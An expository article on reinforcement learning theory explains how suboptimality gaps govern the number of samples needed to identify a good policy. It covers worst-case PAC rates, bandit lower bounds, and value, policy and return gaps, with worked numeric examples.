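# How suboptimality gaps determine the number of samples needed to learn a good policy in reinforcement learning

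## The learning problem and the worst-case cost of solving it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with learning to act by trial and error. A learner takes an action, sees the outcome and the reward, and after enough trials settles on a way of behaving that earns a good total reward. Trials take time and money, so theorists have long tried to work out how many a learner needs. The number varies greatly between problems, and much of the variation comes from the suboptimality gap, the reward lost by making a wrong choice. Theorists began, however, by asking how many trials the hardest problem of a given size requires.

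### Decision problems with several steps

The usual model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states, A actions and, in the finite-horizon version, a fixed number H of steps. At step h, the learner in state s picks an action a, receives a reward with mean r_h(s,a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P_h(s′|s,a). Mean rewards are assumed throughout to lie between 0 and 1. Each run of H steps is called an episode, and the next episode starts again at step 1.

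For example, suppose a shop can hold 0 to 19 crates of a product, and its owner orders 0 to 4 more each evening for ten days. The state is the stock, the action is the order, and the reward is the day's profit, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, so S = 20, A = 5 and H = 10. Customer demand is random and higher on Saturday than on Tuesday, so the transition probabilities P_h depend on the step h.

A policy π is a rule that gives an action for each state at each step. The shop has 5²⁰⁰ deterministic policies, a number with 140 digits, so trying them one by one is out of the question. What makes the problem manageable is that the value of a policy breaks up into steps. Write V_h^π(s) for the expected reward from step h to the end, starting in state s and following π. Write Q_h^π(s,a) for the same quantity when the learner first takes action a and follows π only afterwards. The two satisfy the Bellman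 equation:

Q_h^π(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_s′ P_h(s′|s,a) V_{h+1}^π(s′), with V_{H+1}^π = 0.

The best achievable values, V⋆ and Q⋆, obey the same recursion, with V_h^⋆(s) equal to the largest Q_h^⋆(s,a) over all actions a. Anyone who knows r and P can therefore compute them by starting on the last day, where Q⋆ is just the reward, and working backwards. For the shop, this takes 20 × 5 × 10 = 1,000 numbers, and the best policy is then to take the action with the largest Q⋆ in each state on each day. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, distinguish classical MDP theory, where the model is known, from reinforcement learning, where the learner has to estimate the model, directly or indirectly, through interaction.

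### What the learner has to deliver

In best-policy identification, the goal is to find a good policy and then stop. An algorithm for this task needs a rule for choosing what to play in each episode, a rule for when to stop, and a rule for choosing the policy π̂ it returns. It is (ε, δ)-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, on every MDP in the class under study, the value of π̂ at the start of an episode is within ε of the optimal value with probability at least 1 − δ. Its sample complexity is the number of episodes it plays before stopping, which is random because the stopping rule depends on the data.

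Another goal is low regret. The regret over K episodes is the total reward the learner gives up by not playing the best policy from the start. It equals the sum of V⋆ − V^{π_k} at the starting state, where π_k is the policy played in episode k. A learner that aims at low regret must collect reward while it learns, but it never has to return a policy. A learner that aims at identification can deliberately play badly to gather useful data, because only the policy it returns counts. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, argues that high-stakes uses, such as deploying a policy learned from hospital records, call for the guarantee with a stated confidence, since regret is an average and can hide bad episodes.

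In the worst case, the two goals are closely related in difficulty. The smallest regret that any algorithm can guarantee on all MDPs of a given size grows like √(H³SAK). Dividing by K gives the average loss per episode, and setting that equal to ε gives K = H³SA/ε². A learner that picks one of its past policies at random therefore has a small loss on average, but bad picks need not be rare. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Domingues and colleagues, 2020) showed that with this conversion the number of episodes grows like 1/δ², although log(1/δ) ought to be enough. For δ = 0.05, these factors are 400 and about 3.

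The way the learner gets its data matters too. An online learner starts each episode at the beginning and can observe a state only by reaching it, so the shop learns what happens with 17 crates on day eight only if it has 17 crates on day eight. A generative model is a simulator that returns a sample from any state and action on request. In the worst case, this access does not greatly reduce the amount of data needed. Ménard and colleagues report that the optimal number of simulator calls is of order H⁴SA log(1/δ)/ε². The H³SA/ε² episodes needed online contain H transitions each, so the total number of transitions depends on H, S, A and ε in the same way.

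### The worst-case rate

Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved the lower bound for transitions that may change from step to step. For any (ε, δ)-PAC algorithm there is an MDP on which the expected number of episodes is at least

H³SA log(1/δ) / (3456 ε²).

The theorem requires ε ≤ H/24, δ ≤ 1/16 and a horizon long enough for the learner to walk down a tree made of the states. In the proof, the learner begins in a waiting state, where it may stay for up to a third of the horizon. It then walks down the tree to a leaf it chooses and takes one last action there. This action leads either to a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step over the last part of the episode, or to a bad state, which gives no reward. The two states are equally likely, except that one combination of time, leaf and action, unknown to the learner, may make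 the good state slightly more likely.

There are of order HSA combinations, and each episode tests one. The rewarded part of the episode lasts at least H/3 steps, so a tilt of order ε/H is enough to make the secret combination worth 2ε. A learner that misses it then fails. Detecting a tilt of size x in a fair coin takes about 1/x² tosses, so about H²/ε² here. Multiplying this by the number of combinations gives the rate H³SA/ε². If the transitions are the same at every step, it no longer matters when the learner leaves, and one factor of H drops out.

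In this construction, the learner can reach any leaf at any permitted time with certainty. The problem is hard because the learner must compare a great many nearly equal options. This helps explain why a simulator does not improve the worst case.

Ménard and colleagues gave a matching algorithm, BPI-UCBVI, which always plays the policy that looks best under optimistic estimates of the values. It also computes from its data an upper limit on how far the current policy can fall short of the best one, and it stops when that limit drops to ε. It needs on the order of H³SA log(1/δ)/ε² episodes, up to further logarithmic factors. When they published it, the only lower bound to compare it with had H² in place of H³. They conjectured that the lower bound could be raised to H³, and the tree construction later confirmed this.

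For the shop, with ε = 0.1, which is one per cent of the largest possible total reward, the rate gives

SAH³/ε² = 20 × 5 × 1,000 / 0.01 = 10,000,000 episodes,

before any logarithm. An episode lasts ten days, so this is about 270,000 years of shopkeeping. Halving ε multiplies the figure by four, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by eight.

Ten million is a rate that omits constants, so it does not predict the number of episodes needed. The constant in the lower bound would reduce it to roughly 8,700 episodes at δ = 0.05 (the full tree in the proof does not have exactly 20 states, so this is approximate). The upper bound for BPI-UCBVI has a constant of 5904·e²⁶, about 10¹⁵, and a squared logarithm. It also holds only for ε ≤ 1/S², which is 0.0025 for the shop, so it does not cover ε = 0.1.

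Restrictions of this kind were common throughout the literature. Most algorithms with the right leading term also had a second term that dominated until the learner had played very many episodes. For the original UCBVI, which BPI-UCBVI builds on, that term is S²AH³/ε, or 20 million episodes for the shop, twice the leading term. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed the extra term and obtained the rate SAH³/ε² for every ε up to H, but with logarithms raised to a high power.

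*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, October 2026) also removed the logarithms from the leading term. Earlier algorithms add to each estimate an uncertainty bonus containing a fixed factor log K, which ends up in the regret. The new algorithm uses a logarithm that shrinks as visits to a state and action accumulate. It sometimes underestimates a value as a result, and most of the proof controls that underestimation. For large K, this gives the first regret bound of order √(H³SAK) without logarithms. To use the algorithm for identification, the learner makes about log₂(2/δ) independent runs, draws one policy at random from each, plays each drawn policy enough times to estimate its value, and returns the one with the highest estimate. This avoids the 1/δ² dependence and gives the first algorithm to match the lower bound up to a constant.

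The match holds only when ε is at most 1/(S log²(eHSA)), about 0.0008 for the shop, and δ is not exponentially small. For larger ε, a term of order H³S³A log⁴(eHSA) log(2/δ) dominates. At the shop's size and ε = 0.1, this term is about 1.6 × 10¹¹ episodes before multiplying by log(2/δ) and an unstated constant. According to the formula Zamir and colleagues give for it, the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, converted in the same way, has a fifth-power logarithm of about 110,000, which puts its guarantee near 10¹² episodes before the same two factors. A problem like the shop may well need only about ten million episodes in the worst case, but the guarantees proved at this accuracy are still much higher.

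### Two problems of the same size

*Towards Instance-Optimality in Online PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann, 2023) compares two MDPs with the same S, A and H. The first has deterministic transitions and a tree structure, and one trajectory has a much higher return than any other. In the second, all actions give the same reward, but the learner does not know this.

The MDP with one good path is easy to learn. With deterministic transitions, a learner can try every reachable combination of state, action and step once in at most SAH episodes, which is 1,000 at the shop's size. The good path has a much higher return than the others, so after a few repeats to average out any noise in the rewards, the learner can identify it and stop.

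A PAC algorithm needs the full worst-case number of samples even on the flat MDP, where every policy is optimal and any answer would be right. Its guarantee must hold on every MDP, including those that are flat except for one hidden combination worth 2ε. An algorithm that stopped early on the flat MDP would be correct there but would fail on one of these others, so it has to test every combination enough to rule them out. Domingues and colleagues prove their lower bound on a flat MDP, the version of the tree in which no combination changes the odds.

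The worst-case rate is the same for both MDPs because it depends only on S, A, H, ε and δ. It is a maximum over all problems of that size, and the flat MDP determines it. An algorithm that used ten million episodes on the MDP with one good path would still count as worst-case optimal, as would one that stopped after a few thousand. Zhang and colleagues motivate a finer analysis by observing that algorithms often do much better in practice than their worst-case guarantees suggest.

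A problem-dependent, or instance-dependent, bound replaces the size of the MDP with a quantity that depends on the particular MDP. Al-Marjani and colleagues write the general form as C(M, ε) log(1/δ), up to constant and logarithmic factors, where C depends on the suboptimality gaps of the MDP M and on how likely the learner is to reach each state. Such bounds can also depend on other features of the MDP. Zhang and colleagues prove regret bounds that shrink when the environment is nearly deterministic or when even the best policy earns little.

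Under an instance-dependent guarantee, the returned policy must still be within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ on every MDP. But the algorithm needs fewer episodes when the problem is easy, without being told in advance that it is easy. *Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) gives a bound of this type whose complexity measure is never larger than the worst-case rate and is far smaller on some problems.

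Such a bound can't be used to calculate the number of samples in advance, because C(M, ε) depends on quantities the learner is trying to estimate. A small C for one algorithm also doesn't prove that no other algorithm could do better on the same MDP. Proving that requires a lower bound for the particular MDP. Al-Marjani and colleagues proved the first such bound for general MDPs and any ε in the online setting in 2023.

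## Why telling two actions apart costs about one over the gap squared

The simplest problem in which a gap affects the number of samples needed to learn has one state and one step. The learner picks one of A actions, receives a random reward, and starts again. Theorists call this a multi-armed bandit. For example, a company that shows each visitor one of two versions of a web page to learn which sells more faces a bandit with two actions. An episode is a single sample, and a policy is a single action. Let μ_a be the mean reward of action a, and let action 1 have the highest mean. The gap of action a is then Δ_a = μ_1 − μ_a. The learner doesn't know the means or which action is best.

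### How many samples are enough

Suppose there are two actions with gap Δ, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average μ̂ of n independent rewards can stray from the true mean μ:

P(|μ̂ − μ| ≥ x) ≤ 2 exp(−2nx²).

Setting the right-hand side to δ/2 for each action and solving for x gives x = √(ln(4/δ)/(2n)). With probability at least 1 − δ, both averages are then within x of their means. Once x is below Δ/2, the better action must also have the higher average, and this happens after about

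n = 2 ln(4/δ)/Δ²

samples of each action. For δ = 0.05, that is about 880 samples of each action at a gap of 0.1, and about 220 at a gap of 0.2. The gap enters squared because the error of an average shrinks only like 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times the data. Confidence is much cheaper: making δ a hundred times smaller only about doubles n.

This calculation assumes that the learner knows Δ and can fix n beforehand. A learner that doesn't know Δ has to look at the data as they arrive and decide when the difference is clear. Each look is another chance to be misled, so the intervals must be a little wider. Action elimination handles both difficulties. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, gave this version:

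1. Start with all A actions.
2. In round t, sample every remaining action once and update its average.
3. Compute the width α_t = √(ln(cAt²/δ)/t), where c is a constant larger than 4.
4. Drop every action whose average is at least 2α_t below the highest average.
5. Repeat until one action remains, and return it.

By Hoeffding's inequality, an action's average in round t is off by α_t or more with probability at most 2δ/(cAt²). These probabilities sum to less than δ over all rounds and actions, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every average stays within α_t of its mean in every round. The best action's average then never falls 2α_t behind another, so the best action is never eliminated. The average of an action with gap Δ_a trails the best action's average by at least Δ_a − 2α_t, so that action is eliminated by the time α_t reaches Δ_a/4. This takes on the order of ln(A/(δΔ_a))/Δ_a² rounds,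 and summing over the suboptimal actions gives the total.

The constants in the guarantee are loose. For two actions with Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, it allows about 42,000 rounds, but a typical run ends after about 9,000, when 2α_t has fallen to the size of the gap. Jamieson and Nowak, in *Best-arm Identification Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits in the Fixed Confidence Setting*, use narrower intervals, in which the term that accounts for repeated checks grows only like log log t. They also report that, at least for two actions, no method can remove a factor of log log(1/Δ) as the gap shrinks. The number of samples therefore grows like 1/Δ² times a factor that increases very slowly as the gap shrinks.

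### Why no learner can manage with fewer

Every learner needs about 1/Δ² samples to tell two actions apart. To prove this, theorists compare the bandit ν that the learner faces with another bandit ν′ in which a different action is best. A correct learner must return different answers on the two, so it needs enough data to distinguish them.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p, q) measures how much evidence one sample from p gives, on average, against the hypothesis that it came from q. For two Gaussian distributions with variance 1 and means x apart, it equals x²/2. Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, proved that any learner that eventually stops satisfies

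Σ_a E_ν[N_a] KL(ν_a, ν′_a) ≥ d(P_ν(E), P_ν′(E)),

where N_a is the number of samples of action a, E is any event that the data settle by the time the learner stops, and d(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1−x) log((1−x)/(1−y)). The left side is the expected evidence against ν′. The right side measures how differently the learner behaves on the two bandits.

Let E be the event that the learner returns action 1. A correct learner returns action 1 with probability at least 1 − δ on ν, where action 1 is best, and with probability at most δ on ν′, where it isn't. The right side is then at least log(1/(2.4δ)), which is 2.12 for δ = 0.05.

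The inequality holds for every ν′ with a different best action, so the proof can choose the one that is hardest to rule out. One option is to raise the mean of action 2 by slightly more than Δ and leave action 1 unchanged. Each sample of action 2 then provides Δ²/2 of evidence, so the learner needs at least (2/Δ²) log(1/(2.4δ)) samples of it. Lowering the mean of action 1 by the same amount instead gives the same lower bound for action 1, so the total is at least (4/Δ²) log(1/(2.4δ)).

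Moving both actions gives a stronger bound. Lower action 1 by Δ/2 and raise action 2 by a hair more than Δ/2, so that they meet in the middle with action 2 just ahead. Every sample, of either action, now gives evidence of only about (Δ/2)²/2 = Δ²/8. The expected total number of samples τ therefore satisfies

E[τ] ≥ (8/Δ²) log(1/(2.4δ)).

For δ = 0.05, this is about 420 samples at a gap of 0.2, about 1,700 at 0.1 and about 170,000 at 0.01. The learner can't lower the figure by favouring one action, because a sample of either gives the same amount of evidence. The constant 8 is also exact as δ approaches 0. Kaufmann and colleagues show that a rule Herbert Robbins published in 1970, which samples both actions equally and stops when the difference in totals is large enough, needs (8/Δ²) log(1/δ) samples in that limit.

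If the rewards have variance σ², the bound is multiplied by σ². Coin flips that are close to fair have variance of about 1/4, so at a gap of 0.1 their lower bound is about 420 samples, roughly a quarter of the 1,750 or so in total from the Hoeffding calculation. When the two actions have different standard deviations σ_1 and σ_2, the number of samples needed becomes 2(σ_1 + σ_2)²/Δ² times the logarithm. The learner should sample the noisier action more, since sampling both equally can take up to twice as many samples.

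Prior knowledge can reduce the number of samples needed, because it rules out alternatives. If the learner knows the two means but not which action has which, the only alternative is the bandit with the means swapped. Each sample gives evidence Δ²/2 against it, so a classical sequential test needs only about (2/Δ²) log(1/δ) samples, a quarter as many as without that knowledge. The number of samples thus depends on the nearest problem that the learner can't rule out beforehand.

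### More than two actions

With many actions, the learner must also decide how to divide its samples. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, found the best division. Let w_a be the proportion of samples that go to action a, and let Alt(μ) be the set of bandits with a different best action. Their lower bound has the form E[τ] ≥ T⋆ log(1/(2.4δ)), where

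1/T⋆ = max_w min_{λ ∈ Alt(μ)} Σ_a w_a KL(μ_a, λ_a).

The learner chooses the proportions, and the alternative that is hardest to exclude under those proportions then determines the cost. For Gaussian rewards with variance 1, the cheapest way to make action a the best is to move it and action 1 to their weighted average. The formula becomes

1/T⋆ = max_w min_{a≠1} [w_1 w_a/(w_1 + w_a)] · Δ_a²/2.

At the optimum, all the rivals of action 1 are equally hard to exclude.

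Suppose there are five actions, and the four worse ones have gaps 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. Solving the formula gives about 44% of the samples to the best action, 43% to the action with gap 0.1, 6% to each action with gap 0.2, and 1% to the action with gap 0.4. T⋆ is about 930, so the lower bound at δ = 0.05 is about 1,970 samples. Dividing the samples equally would require at least 4,240, because most of them would go to actions that are easy to exclude.

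No simple formula gives T⋆ in general, but for Gaussian rewards Garivier and Kaufmann show that it lies between Σ_a 2σ²/Δ_a² and twice that sum. The sum includes the best action, using the gap of the second-best action. In the example, the bounds are 512.5 and 1,025. The familiar rule of adding up sample counts of 1/Δ_a² is therefore right to within a factor of two. Al-Marjani and colleagues show that their lower bound for exact identification in MDPs reduces to the bandit bound when there is one state and one step.

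The best sampling proportions depend on the unknown means, so a learner has to estimate them as it goes. Garivier and Kaufmann's algorithm, Track-and-Stop, computes the best proportions for the current averages and samples whichever action is furthest behind its share. This rule alone can fail, because a few unlucky early rewards can make a good action look bad, and the learner then stops sampling it and never corrects the estimate. To prevent this, the algorithm samples any action that has fewer than about √t samples after t rounds. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) uses the same sampling rules for bandits with several best actions.

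As δ goes to zero, the expected number of samples that Track-and-Stop uses, divided by log(1/δ), approaches T⋆. Wagenmaker and colleagues object that tracking the optimal proportions usually pays off only in this limit, which makes such algorithms impractical. Garivier and Kaufmann's simulations are more encouraging. They ran several algorithms 3,000 times at δ = 0.1 on two bandits with yes-or-no rewards:

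| Mean rewards | Track-and-Stop | Elimination with a likelihood-ratio test | Elimination with confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.45, 0.43, 0.4 | 4,052 | 4,516 | 9,590 |
| 0.3, 0.21, 0.2, 0.19, 0.18 | 1,406 | 3,078 | 3,334 |

On the bandit with four actions, most of the saving comes from a sharper test for when two actions differ, and the division of samples matters little. The division matters a lot on the bandit with five actions, where the best action should get 34% of the samples and the runner-up 25%, but elimination always samples the last two actions equally often. These bandits are small, so the simulations don't show how well tracking does with hundreds of actions. For Gaussian rewards, *A Non-asymptotic Approach to Best-Arm Identification for Gaussian Bandits* (2021) proves a guarantee that doesn't rely on the limit, but for a different strategy, Exploration-Biased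 Sampling.

### Small gaps and the tolerance ε

Identifying the better of two actions takes a very large number of samples when the gap between them is tiny. If two web pages differ by 0.001 in mean reward, and rewards have variance 1, the lower bound at δ = 0.05 is about 17 million visitors. But the gap Δ is also the average loss from choosing the wrong action, so a company that picked the worse page would lose only 0.001 per visitor.

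An (ε, δ)-PAC learner takes advantage of this, since it may return any action within ε of the best. Even-Dar and colleagues adapt action elimination by adding a second way to stop. The learner also stops when each of the k remaining actions has of order log(k/δ)/ε² samples, and it returns the one with the highest average. Up to logarithms, an action with gap Δ_a then costs

min(1/Δ_a², 1/ε²).

With ε = 0.02, an action with a gap of 0.001 requires on the order of 2,500 samples instead of a million. The learner only needs its estimates to be accurate to about ε, so it doesn't need to know that the gap is small.

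The change-of-measure argument shows that this cap is about right. For returning action 1 to be wrong in the alternative bandit, action a's mean must now be more than ε above action 1's, so it has to rise by just over Δ_a + ε. For Gaussian rewards, each sample of action a provides about (Δ_a + ε)²/2 of evidence against this alternative, so ruling it out takes on the order of 1/(Δ_a + ε)² samples. That is within a factor of four of min(1/Δ_a², 1/ε²).

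Actions within ε of the best need separate treatment because the learner may correctly return any of them. *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2004) uses the fact that at most one action can be returned with probability above 1/2, so each of the other near-best actions still needs about 1/ε² samples. The paper's bound leaves out actions whose means are far below the best, but those need few samples anyway. If all A actions are equally good, every gap is zero and the total number of samples needed is of order (A/ε²) log(1/δ). This case is the one-state version of the flat MDP.

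Even-Dar and colleagues also gave an algorithm, median elimination, that attains the rate (A/ε²) log(1/δ) on every bandit. It samples all remaining actions, drops the worse half, and repeats with a tighter accuracy. In theory, sampling every action equally and picking the best average needs more samples by a factor of log A. But for A = 5, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, equal sampling takes about 2,100 samples per action, while median elimination takes about 30,000 per action in its first round alone. Jamieson and Nowak tested a method that uses median elimination as a subroutine and found that it barely beat equal sampling.

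### Why regret grows only like 1/Δ

Regret measures lost reward instead of the number of samples. Each time the learner plays an action with gap Δ, it loses Δ in expected reward. If it needs on the order of (log K)/Δ² plays over K rounds to be sure that the action is worse, it loses on the order of (log K)/Δ in total.

The log K comes from the same argument as before. If the learner rarely plays action 2, it loses reward on almost every one of the K rounds in the alternative bandit where action 2 is best. To keep the regret low on both bandits, the learner must make this mistake with probability about 1/K, so log K replaces log(1/δ). The alternative changes only action 2, raising its mean reward by slightly more than Δ, because the learner plays action 1 almost all the time and would soon notice a change there. When rewards are Gaussian with variance 1, the learner must therefore play action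 2 about 2 log K/Δ² times. The regret is then about 2 log K/Δ, which is the lower bound that Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 for large K.

For a million rounds and a gap of 0.1, this means about 2,800 plays of the worse action and a regret of about 280. At a gap of 0.01, it means about 280,000 plays and a regret of about 2,800. Making the gap ten times smaller multiplies the plays by a hundred but the regret only by ten.

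Regret also can't exceed ΔK, the loss from always playing the worse action. Over a million rounds with a gap of 0.001, the formula 2 log K/Δ gives about 28,000, but the learner can lose at most 1,000. The two expressions are equal at a gap of about 0.005, where the regret is around 5,000. This is the hardest gap for a million rounds. Regret at the hardest gap grows like √K up to logarithms, as in the worst-case bound for MDPs. Wagenmaker and colleagues also report regret bounds for MDPs that in many cases sum log K/Δ over states, actions and steps.

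Minimizing regret and identifying the best action also call for different sampling. Playing the best action adds no regret, so a learner that minimizes regret well plays it almost all the time. To identify the better of two equally noisy actions, however, a learner should sample both about equally. Jamieson and Nowak compared elimination algorithms with upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, which were designed to keep regret low and always play the action with the highest plausible mean. They note that with two actions, UCB tends to sample the better one far more often than the other, so much of its data does little to help identify the better action.

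## Computing the gaps of a problem with several steps

In a bandit, the gap of an action is the best action's mean reward minus its own. In a problem with several steps, an action also affects which states come next, and the learner may rarely reach the state where it makes the choice. A mistake can therefore greatly reduce the expected return from that state but barely reduce the expected return from the start of the episode. Theorists have defined several kinds of gap that account for this differently.

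### Value gaps

The value gap of action a in state s at step h is

Δ_h(s,a) = V_h^⋆(s) − Q_h^⋆(s,a).

The gap of an action a is the expected reward lost by taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. It is never negative, and it is zero for at least one action in every state. Anyone who knows the rewards and transitions can compute it by working backwards from the last step, as before, and then doing one subtraction per action. This takes on the order of S²AH operations (Kone and Jamieson, 2026, *Optimal Posterior Sampling for Policy Identification in Tabular Markov Decision Processes*), because each of the SAH values needs a sum over up to S next states. For the shop, this is about 20,000 multiplications.

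A two-step problem, whose structure comes from Wagenmaker and colleagues, illustrates the definitions. Each episode starts in s0, where action a1 leads to s1 with probability 0.99 and to s2 with probability 0.01, while a2 always leads to s2. Rewards come only at step 2. In s1, the mean reward is 0.9 for a1 and 0.7 for a2. In s2, it is 0.5 for a1 and 0.4 for a2. A driver choosing between a motorway and side roads faces a similar problem if a closure forces motorway drivers onto the side roads on one trip in a hundred.

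At step 2, Q⋆ is just the mean reward, so V⋆ is 0.9 in s1 and 0.5 in s2. The value gap of a2 is 0.2 in s1 and 0.1 in s2. At step 1,

Q⋆(s0,a1) = 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.896,
Q⋆(s0,a2) = 0.5,

so the value gap of a2 in s0 is 0.396. Action a1 is the best choice in all three states.

These figures assume optimal play after the first action. If a learner always took a2 in s1, then a1 in s0 would be worth 0.698, and its advantage over a2 would shrink to 0.198. If the reward for a2 in s1 were also below 0.49, a2 would look like the better choice in s0. This is one reason to work backwards from the last step when learning, as well as when computing the gaps.

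Many bounds use only the minimum gap Δ_min, the smallest positive value gap over all states, actions and steps. *Q-Learning with Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Regret* (2025) lists five earlier papers that define it this way. *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xue and Zheng, 2026) also defines a minimum for each step. In the example, the minimum is 0.396 at step 1 and 0.1 at step 2, so Δ_min = 0.1. In a bound based on Δ_min alone, every wrong action counts as if it were the hardest to rule out. Summing 1/Δ² over the three wrong actions gives about 131, but using Δ_min for each gives 300.

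Value gaps are zero for the best actions, although a learner has to sample those too. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore define an effective gap:

- If Δ_h(s,a) > 0, the effective gap is Δ_h(s,a).
- If a is the only optimal action in s at step h, the effective gap is the smallest positive gap in that state at that step.
- If a is one of several optimal actions, the effective gap is zero.

The second rule follows the bandit case, where confirming that an action is best takes about as many samples of it as of the second-best action. In the example, a1 therefore has the same effective gap as a2 in each state, which is 0.396 in s0, 0.2 in s1 and 0.1 in s2.

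### Policy gaps

The policy gap Δ(π) = V_1^⋆ − V_1^π is the expected reward that policy π loses over a whole episode. An (ε, δ)-PAC learner must return a policy whose gap is at most ε. The example has eight deterministic policies, but a policy that takes a2 in s0 never reaches s1, so its choice there makes no difference. That leaves six cases:

| States where the policy takes a2 | Expected reward | Policy gap |
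|---|---|---|
| None | 0.896 | 0 |
| s2 | 0.895 | 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 |
| s1 | 0.698 | 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 |
| s1 and s2 | 0.697 | 0.198 + 0.001 = 0.199 |
| s0 | 0.5 | 0.396 |
| s0 and s2 | 0.4 | 0.396 + 0.1 = 0.496 |

In every row, the policy gap is the sum of the value gaps of the actions taken, each multiplied by the probability that the policy takes it. This holds in every finite-horizon MDP. To prove it, let D_h(s) = V_h^⋆(s) − V_h^π(s) be the loss of a deterministic policy π from state s onwards, and let a = π_h(s). Adding and subtracting Q_h^⋆(s,a) gives

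D_h(s) = [V_h^⋆(s) − Q_h^⋆(s,a)] + [Q_h^⋆(s,a) − Q_h^π(s,a)].

The first bracket is the value gap of a. In the second, both terms contain the same immediate reward, which cancels. What remains is the expected difference in value at the next state, so

D_h(s) = Δ_h(s,a) + Σ_s′ P_h(s′|s,a) D_{h+1}(s′).

The loss after the last step is zero. Applying the equation repeatedly from the starting state therefore gives

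Δ(π) = Σ_{h,s,a} w_h^π(s,a) Δ_h(s,a),

where w_h^π(s,a) is the probability that π is in state s and takes action a at step h.

If transitions are deterministic, each of these probabilities is 0 or 1, so every suboptimal policy loses at least Δ_min. With random transitions, a policy can lose far less. In the example, the smallest positive policy gap is 0.001, one hundredth of Δ_min. Policy gaps can also exceed every value gap, since losses add up over the steps. The largest policy gap in the example is 0.496, while the largest value gap is 0.396.

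A learner doesn't know V⋆, so it can't directly measure the value gaps in this identity. What it can measure is how much better another action would be if it kept its own choices at all later steps. Let ε_h(s) be the loss of policy π̂ in state s by this measure. The policy gap then satisfies

Δ(π̂) ≤ Σ_{h,s} w_h^{π⋆}(s) ε_h(s),

where the weights are now the probabilities that the optimal policy visits each state. Wagenmaker and colleagues note that this bound holds, but they work with a looser one, because the learner doesn't know the optimal policy. At each step, the looser bound uses the visitation probabilities of whichever policy makes the sum largest. The identity and both bounds are forms of the performance-difference lemma, which Wagenmaker and colleagues trace to work by Sham Kakade in 2003.

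For example, take the policy that chooses a2 in s0 and s1 and a1 in s2. In the identity, its whole loss of 0.396 comes from s0, because it never reaches s1. In the second calculation, the loss in s0 is only 0.698 − 0.5 = 0.198, because the policy would also choose a suboptimal action in s1. The remaining 0.198 comes from s1, which the optimal policy visits with probability 0.99 and where the loss is 0.2.

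The bound also implies that a policy is within ε of the best if every ε_h(s) is at most ε/H. For ε = 0.1 in the example, this condition allows a loss of at most 0.05 in each state. The learner would therefore have to find the better action in s2, even though choosing the worse one lowers the expected reward by only 0.001 per episode. A finer condition takes into account how likely the learner is to reach each state.

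### States that no optimal policy reaches

The identity also shows that a policy loses nothing by acting badly in a state it never enters. Dann, Mohri and colleagues (2021) use this in *Beyond Value-Function Gaps* to argue that value gaps can make a problem look much harder than it is. In their example, a self-driving car that runs a red light at a crowded junction is certain to crash. Steering might make the crash slightly less severe, but a learner doesn't need to find the best way to steer. It only needs to learn to stop at red lights, which takes only a few samples because the loss from running one is so large.

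Their formal example has two decision points. At the first, one action leads to a reward of c + g, and the other leads to the second decision point, where the two actions earn g and 0. Here c is much larger than g. The wrong action has a value gap of c at the first decision point and g at the second. Regret bounds based on value gaps add up terms of the form (log K)/gap, where K is the number of episodes, so they include (log K)/g. For K = 1,000,000, c = 0.5 and g = 0.001, this term is about 13,800, while (log K)/c is about 28.

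After about log K/c² visits to the second decision point, the learner knows that neither action there can make up for losing c. It then stops going there, without making the larger number of visits it would need to find out which of the two actions is better. It still has to make those early visits, because it doesn't know at the start that going there is a bad choice.

Dann and colleagues turn this argument into a new definition of the gap. Call an action with a positive value gap a mistake, and let B be the event that a policy takes action a in state s at step h and has made at least one mistake by then, where a itself can count as the mistake. The return gap is

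Δ_h^ret(s,a) = max{ Δ_h(s,a), min_π (1/H) E_π[ Σ_{ℓ≤h} Δ_ℓ(s_ℓ,a_ℓ) | B ] }.

The minimum is over all deterministic policies under which B has positive probability. If no such policy exists, the return gap is zero. The second term is the smallest loss that any of these policies incurs up to and including the state, divided by H. For the wrong action at the second decision point, the value gap is g, but the return gap is (c + g)/2, about 0.25.

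They prove a regret bound that sums log K/Δ^ret, weighted by variances, over all actions with a positive return gap. The earlier bound for the same algorithm, StrongEuler, sums log K/Δ over the wrong actions and adds log K/Δ_min for every optimal one. In the two-step example with s0, s1 and s2, leaving out the factors for variance and horizon, the earlier sum is 47.5 log K and the new one is 22.6 log K. Most of the reduction comes from dropping a1 in s0 and s1, actions that a learner can take only if it has made no mistakes.

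The new definition still counts small gaps that matter. Dann and colleagues extend their example with a choice on the optimal path, where the wrong action lowers the return by g/2. Any good learner must then have regret of order log K/g, because it has to stay on the optimal path and choose well along it. But the earlier bound includes a log K/g term for every optimal action in parts of the problem that the learner reaches only by mistake, so it can be larger by a factor of order SA. The new bound includes such a term only for actions close to the optimal path.

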